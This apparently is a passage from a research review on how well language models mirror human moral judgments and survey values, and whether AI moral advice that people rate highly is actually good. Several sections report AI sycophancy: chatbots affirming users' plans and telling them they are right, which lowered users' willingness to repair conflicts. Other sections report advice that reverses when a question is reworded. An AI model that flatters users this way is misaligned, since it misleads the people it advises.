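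The first two terms come from errors in the average and the spread, and correlation appears only in the last. In the invented example, the mean squared error is 2, all from the model's wider spread.

Real models make this kind of error. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared 940 people's ratings of 60 situations with predictions from GPT-4o and from text-davinci-003, the model in the 2023 study. The predictions correlated highly with people's ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations, because the models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

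The models also used few distinct scores, nine for one and 16 for the other, while the human ratings took 57 different values. The comparison is a little unfair, because an average over hundreds of people can take almost any value on the scale, while a single rater usually picks round numbers. But having so few scores is still a problem if a researcher wants to replace the human average with a model's rating. Shrinking all the ratings can correct a consistent exaggeration, but no rescaling can separate two situations that received the same score.

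Newer models' ratings can still correlate well with people's without matching them closely. In the 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-5's ratings correlated with people's at least as well as Qwen-3-32B's did, on both old and new scenarios, but its mean squared error was 1.00, compared with 0.57 for Qwen. Because GPT-5's correlation was no lower and neither model's ratings were significantly too high or too low overall, most of the difference in error must come from the spread of GPT-5's ratings. An error of 1.00 means a typical miss of about one point on a scale from -4 to 4, whereas averages from two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.23 points.

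The same exaggeration appears in choices between two options. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) gave models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. They measured the strength of each preference on a scale where 0 means a feature makes no difference. People's preference for saving humans over animals had a strength of 0.6, and GPT-4's was above 0.9. Gender had a weight of 0.4 in GPT-4's choices, compared with 0.1 in people's. GPT-4 usually preferred the same side as people, but much more strongly. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* reports a similar pattern for the Claude 4.5 models and recent GPT models, which gave confident answers to dilemmas on which people were close to evenly divided.

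### The same verdict for different reasons

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and models can agree that an act is wrong but disagree about why, using 500 short items about everyday conduct, duties, fairness, welfare and character. Three people judged each item. ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of items, and pairs of people agreed with each other about as often.

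When people or models judged an everyday act to be wrong, they also chose which of ten principles it violated, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of choices by dividing the number of principles in both sets by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model, so models differed from people in their reasons only somewhat more than people differed from each other. The overlap between two of the leading models was much higher, at 0.69.

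The models' uniformity matters more for research than the modest gap in reasons. Given the warning that each model can stand in for only one participant, a psychologist might hope to use several models, but three models that give nearly the same reasons add little to one. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) also found less diversity in models when it compared the moral values that people and models mention in explaining their verdicts on dilemmas. People scored 0.57 on a measure of diversity and models scored 0.46. However, Machidon's study had only five annotators, and neither study shows what produced a model's verdict, which may have little to do with the reasons the model gives.

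### How WorldValuesBench measures differences between people

Value prediction is the task of predicting how a person with given demographic attributes would answer a question about values. Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, including Tandon, Dillion and Gray, built a large test of this task, *WORLDVALUESBENCH* (2024), from the World Values Survey. In the wave they used, interviewers questioned 94,728 people in 64 countries or territories between 2017 and 2022. The group turned 239 of the survey's value questions into requests for a numerical rating, and 42 other questions into descriptions of the participant's background. Each of the test's more than 20 million examples pairs a participant's background with one value question and that participant's answer.

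Running a model on all of them would be expensive, so the group also made a smaller probe set. It has 36 questions, three from each of the survey's 12 categories, and sorts people by continent, urban or rural residence, and four levels of education. Of the 48 possible combinations, 46 had enough participants. The set includes five answers to each question from each of these 46, for a total of 8,280 examples.

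The score compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's. After rescaling all answers to run from 0 to 1, let $U(x)$ be the share of people whose answer is $x$ or lower, and $V(x)$ the same share for the model. The Wasserstein distance is

$$W_1(U,V) = \int_0^1 |U(x) - V(x)|\,dx$$

The distance measures how far one distribution of answers must move to match the other, and zero means they are identical. Suppose half the people answer 0 and half answer 1, while the model always answers 0.5. The model matches the average exactly, but every answer would have to move by half the scale, so the distance is 0.5. The distance is also smaller when the model's answers are closer to people's. If everyone answers 1 on a ten-point scale, a model that always answers 2 has a much smaller distance than one that always answers 10.

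The 2024 results, for all groups together, were as follows:

| Model | Questions with a distance under 0.2 | Questions with a distance under 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 11.1% | 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.0% | 33.3% |

All four models are now obsolete. Alpaca and Vicuna did worse than a baseline that spread its answers evenly over the scale, and worse still when the prompt described the participant, though the other two models improved with that information. The 0.2 threshold is generous, since it allows an average shift of 1.8 points on a ten-point question.

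Newer scores on the probe set are hard to compare with these. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20B answer as some 93,000 invented people with different cultural attitudes. The distance was under 0.2 in 57% of cases, or 59% when larger groups counted for more. Greco and colleagues scored each demographic group separately, which is harder than matching everyone at once, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean a decline since GPT-3.5.

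Scoring by group is also limited by the probe set, which has only five human answers per group and question. If a group splits evenly between the two ends of a scale, a model that predicts this perfectly would still score a distance of about 0.19 on average, because five randomly chosen people can't split evenly. Much of the apparent group-level error could therefore be noise in the human sample.

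### Individuals, groups and whole populations

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, avoided that problem by using the full survey for 16 of the same questions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama models a real participant's country, age group, sex, education and type of settlement, and asked for that person's answer. They compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among other people with the same attributes. The table was right 39% of the time, compared with 17% to 25% for the models.

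The gap is smaller if near misses count. The three larger models were off by about 1.85 scale points on average, and the lookup table by 1.74. On questions from an American survey, the best models tied with the table. A model could still be useful for questions nobody has asked, because the table can't be built until someone has run the survey. But doing worse than the table means these models added nothing to what the demographic attributes already revealed.

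No method can predict people's answers very well from their backgrounds, because people with the same background often disagree. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem by describing each person with 11 attributes and dropping cases where people with identical descriptions gave different answers. Most of the well-known models they tested still predicted 45% to 49% of answers correctly, and a small model they trained for the task reached 48.6%, about the same as GPT-4o. The filter could do little, however, because about two thirds of the sample had a description that nobody else shared.

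Models' answers also depend far more on group membership than people's do. In the American data, Chen and colleagues found that political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% and up to 67%. A researcher who relied on the models' answers would find sharp political divides where there are hardly any. The larger models were no better than the smallest in this respect, and often worse.

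Part of the exaggeration probably comes from asking for one answer at a time. If 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy, a model that always gives the most likely answer will show support of 100% and 0%. Asking the model for the share of people who would choose each option makes the overall spread of answers much more accurate. In the tests by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-4.1 estimated answers to 36 questions about family and gender roles from a 32-country survey published after the model's training data ended. When they asked it 500 times to answer as a randomly chosen participant, the average Wasserstein distance for the pooled sample was 0.20. When they asked once for the shares, it fell to 0.06. The 2024 WorldValuesBench results came from asking for one participant's answer at a time, so they may understate how well even those models could have done.

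Predictions about individuals stayed weak even with better prompts. When Dillion and colleagues described a real participant to Llama 3.3 70B, its answers correlated with that person's at only 0.28. Even GPT-4.1's estimates of each country's average answers correlated with the real averages at 0.60, far below the figures for moral scenarios. The correlation was 0.69 for the United States and 0.34 for Japan.

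Models can also make systematic errors about whole countries. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* that Aliah Zewail and colleagues asked models up to GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on moral concerns. Compared with the answers of 90,802 people, the models overestimated moral concern in Western countries and underestimated it elsewhere, with the largest errors for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Prompting in the local language did not fix this. Asking directly, which works for the spread of answers, is unlikely to be enough here, because the researchers had already asked for the average directly. The models are fairly old, and people who fill in online questionnaires may not be typical of their countries.

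A more promising way to predict an individual's opinions is to tell the model what that person thinks about other things. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, found in American opinion surveys that people with the same demographics and ideology often hold different opinions, and that people with similar opinions often differ in background. Adding a person's most relevant past answers to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 7 points over using demographics and ideology alone. The interview-based simulations by Park and colleagues take this idea much further. Both methods save less effort than an ordinary stand-in because the researcher must question the real person first.

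## Whether moral advice that people rate highly is good advice

A model that predicts moral opinion well does not necessarily give good moral advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, including Tandon and Gray, measured perceived moral expertise, which is how moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct people judge a piece of moral advice to be. The figures here come from press coverage of the 2024 preprint, not of the journal article.

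According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults rated moral explanations written by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other people. They rated the model's explanations as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, though the differences were small. Another 900 people then rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They scored GPT-4o's advice slightly higher than Appiah's on most measures, with no clear difference in nuance. The raters did not know that a program had written some of the advice, but they could often identify it when asked.

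The group's claim became more modest between the preprint and the journal. In the preprint's title, GPT-4o outperforms an expert ethicist, and in its text the group wrote that models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", a line quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. In the published title, GPT-4o only "rivals" the ethicist, and the expertise is "perceived". The published wording describes the evidence better, because ratings measure how good readers think the advice is, and readers may be wrong.

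Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, told Scientific American that someone who reads quickly may balk at an answer that Appiah reached after long thought, and that he saw no reason to trust the average crowd worker's judgment over Appiah's. His objection shows that these ratings can't establish whose advice was better, but not that GPT-4o's was worse.

### Expert raters and hidden sources

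Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, partly address the objection by including raters with relevant expertise. They used 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have trained on Appiah's answers. In the earlier study, GPT-4o's training period overlapped with at least some of the columns. Meincke and colleagues also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style.

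Of the seventeen academics and clergy who took part, six rated single pieces of advice and eleven chose between Appiah's reply and GPT-4's without knowing which was which. The eleven preferred GPT-4's in 55.5% of cases, compared with 51.3% for business students and 59.6% for people recruited online. Meincke and colleagues conclude that experts find the two equally valuable, but the panel is too small to show that. The 95% confidence interval for the experts' preference runs from about 34% to 75%, so experts in general might clearly favor either one. The result does make it unlikely that experts would reject GPT-4's advice almost every time.

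The main experiment randomly assigned 642 people recruited online to one of three conditions:

| What participants saw | Share of choices for AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both replies, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both replies, without their sources | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues interpret the rise from 27% to 47% as people warming to AI advice once they see its quality, but it may also reflect a change in the question. People who saw only the dilemma said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or an AI, while the others said which reply was more useful. Someone could want a human adviser and still find the AI's reply more useful. The last two rows are a cleaner comparison because the question and the replies were the same. There, naming the source lowered the share of people who found the AI's reply more useful by about 7 percentage points.

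In four of the 20 dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after reading its advice. These dilemmas tended to be less emotional, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear. Appiah had given clear directions in these cases, while GPT-4's advice was abstract.

People rated the two sets of advice about equally useful when the sources were hidden. GPT-4o's lead over Appiah in the earlier study may therefore be partly due to style, which Meincke and colleagues had tried to equalize. But the two studies also used different models and dilemmas, so the comparison is only suggestive.

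### Style and agreement

The argument that style drives such ratings began as a reply to a different study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 286 Americans compared GPT-4's explanations of why ten acts were or weren't wrong with explanations by university students. The researchers used the best student answers from a class of 68 and GPT-4's first attempt at each explanation. Nearly all the raters assumed that people had written everything. They judged GPT-4's answers more virtuous, intelligent, fair and trustworthy, but no more compassionate.

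In one pair, both passages condemn an armed robbery. The student objects that the robber hurt an innocent man to feed an addiction, while GPT-4 appeals to the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. A preference between them can hardly reflect which verdict is correct. When the raters later learned that a program had written one passage in each pair, 80% of them identified the program's passage more than half the time. About 70% mentioned word choice as a difference, and as many mentioned length.

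*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), published as a response to Aharoni and colleagues in the same journal, attributes the model's apparent superiority to its style. The argument doesn't automatically apply to Appiah, a much more practised writer than a first-year student. But The Decoder reports that GPT-4o also used more moral and more positive language than Appiah did, which could explain some, but not all, of its lead. Aharoni and colleagues also point out that style is hard to separate from substance, because readers infer a writer's meaning partly from word choice. A kind tone may even be part of what makes advice good.

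People may also give high ratings to advice that takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared a sycophantic model, which tends to affirm whatever the user did, with a less sycophantic one. People trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its responses higher and were more willing to use it again. They also became less willing to repair the conflict they had asked about, perhaps because its responses included less about the other person's point of view. Although some conflicts aren't worth repairing, this is the most direct evidence that advice can earn better ratings while making people behave worse.

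People aren't always more influenced by advice they rate highly. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. They rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, who were untrained and wrote about an eighth as much. The chatbot affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47%. Average donations were £25.80 with the chatbot, £28.30 with a human adviser and £30.40 with no advice. These differences are not statistically significant, although the study can't rule out an effect of a few pounds.

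When the researchers asked ChatGPT the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think ChatGPT was accommodating the user's perspective. If so, ratings of a single written reply, as in the comparisons with Appiah, may be a poor guide to the advice a model gives once a user responds.

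### Advice that depends on the wording

Researchers can test advice for consistency without knowing the right answer. Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. If an adviser says "no" when you ask whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when you ask whether to stay on the call, at least one answer must be wrong.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found this pattern in GPT-4o and other models of its time. One of their experiments used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people's answers to a question and its reverse differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the gap for the four models ranged from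 9.8 to 33.7 points.

The models also favored inaction more strongly than people did. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before. How altruistic a model looks can therefore depend on whether helping requires action.

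GPT-4o is the model that outscored Appiah. Someone who writes to an advice column sees one reply to one version of the question, so they can't tell that a different wording would have reversed the advice. Raters who judge single replies will also miss this fault, however careful they are.

These biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the version without fine-tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, the version fine-tuned on psychology experiments. This comparison covers only one family of models, and newer chatbots may do better. Developers commonly use people's ratings of answers in this training, but Maier told Dolan that such ratings are not enough to detect or prevent these biases.

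### New scenarios and professional philosophers

Most tests of moral reasoning use short scenarios that contain little besides the morally relevant facts, but a real adviser has to pick those facts out from a lot of irrelevant detail. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested six models on both kinds of case. The models, and people with no training in philosophy, identified the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and named other information that would help. Other members of the public then compared pairs of answers without being told who or what had written them.

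Kilov and colleagues turned these choices into a score $\beta$ for each source, with the untrained people's score set at zero. The probability that raters prefer source $i$ to source $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

On 12 published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than the untrained people at any of the five tasks. GPT-4o scored 0.33 at identifying what mattered, which means raters would prefer its answer to a person's about 58% of the time. On 12 new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, three of the six models did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest, at -0.35, which means raters would prefer its answer about 41% of the time. GPT-4o was no longer ahead of people, but it wasn't significantly behind them.

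The human answers had an advantage, because the researchers selected the best of several for each scenario but used each model's first response. They had done the same for the published scenarios, though, so this doesn't explain why the models compared less well on the new ones. All six models are now well behind the best available.

The second experiment also included professional moral philosophers, and raters judged their answers no better than those of untrained people. Perhaps philosophers have no special skill at everyday dilemmas, or perhaps the public doesn't recognize that skill. Either explanation makes GPT-4o's lead over Appiah weaker evidence of moral expertise, because outscoring a philosopher means little if philosophers have no special skill, and public ratings can't show that a model has the skill if the public can't recognize it.

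### Prediction, approval and justification

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on human values. That could mean predicting what people value, giving answers they approve of, or acting on justified values. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Zhao and colleagues built WorldValuesBench to measure prediction and caution against treating it as a guide to how a model should behave. A deployed model should avoid stereotypes and should not always base its answers on a person's demographic attributes. Suppose a model correctly predicts that most people in a user's country disapprove of divorce. It would still be a poor adviser if it assumed that she disapproves too, or treated the majority's view as a reason for her to stay married. Zhao and colleagues also warn developers about aligning a model to individual survey participants, whose values may not represent any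 group they belong to.

Developers already use people's approval directly to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare possible answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method has made chatbots much less likely to produce offensive output, but if people prefer to hear that they are right, it can also train chatbots to tell them that.

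Justifying moral advice is harder because thoughtful people disagree about what is right. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, ask what could give someone good reason to accept an AI system's decision when they think the decision is morally wrong. One possible reason is that the system is more likely than they are to be correct, as a surgeon is about surgery. Another is that a fair democratic process produced the decision, as with an election their side lost.

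The hope that a system could be more reliable than the people who trained it draws on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of $n$ independent voters, where $n$ is odd, has a probability $p$ of being right, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but that falls to about 2% if each voter is right only 40% of the time. Adding voters cancels out random mistakes but makes the majority more likely to repeat shared ones. Likewise, averaging 900 people's ratings of advice gives a precise estimate of what they like, including any prejudice they share.

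Researchers can't check a system's answers to moral controversies the way they can check a face recognition program's answer against a photograph of someone they know. So nobody can show that a system trained on easy cases, where people agree, will be right about the hard ones.

The democratic reason also fails, according to Schuster and Kilov, even if everyone affected takes part in the training. Suppose a society is divided over whether a history of substance abuse should affect someone's place on an organ waiting list. In a referendum, people can debate a stated policy and know what their vote means, but people who label thousands of transplant cases for an AI system can't tell what policy it will learn from their labels. Writing the principles down first, as Anthropic does in a method called constitutional AI, makes the starting point clearer. Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans vote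 on principles and propose their own, but the voters still could not foresee how training would turn the principles into decisions.

This argument is strongest for systems that allocate organs or recommend prison sentences, because the people affected can't opt out. But someone who asks for advice can ignore it, as most participants in the donation experiment may well have done. The demand for consent is also strict. Schuster and Kilov reject crowdsourcing partly because someone could reasonably object to the procedure, and many existing institutions would struggle to meet that standard.

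Schuster and Kilov's own proposal is less demanding. People often accept decisions by unelected officials, such as public health restrictions on smoking, because elected bodies oversee the officials and the officials can give reasons that others can contest. Schuster and Kilov want AI systems to meet the same two conditions. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar propose a similar standard for evaluating models. A model's verdicts should fall within the range of reasonable disagreement, its reasons should be adequate, it should treat similar cases consistently, and its mistakes should at least be understandable. The reversals that Cheung and colleagues found violate the consistency requirement, whatever one's moral theory.

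Few researchers have applied such a standard so far. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, usually from people, and only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable. None checked whether the reasons a model gave had actually produced its verdict. Without that check, a well-argued reply could be a rationalization, and people who contested its reasons might not address the real cause of the decision.
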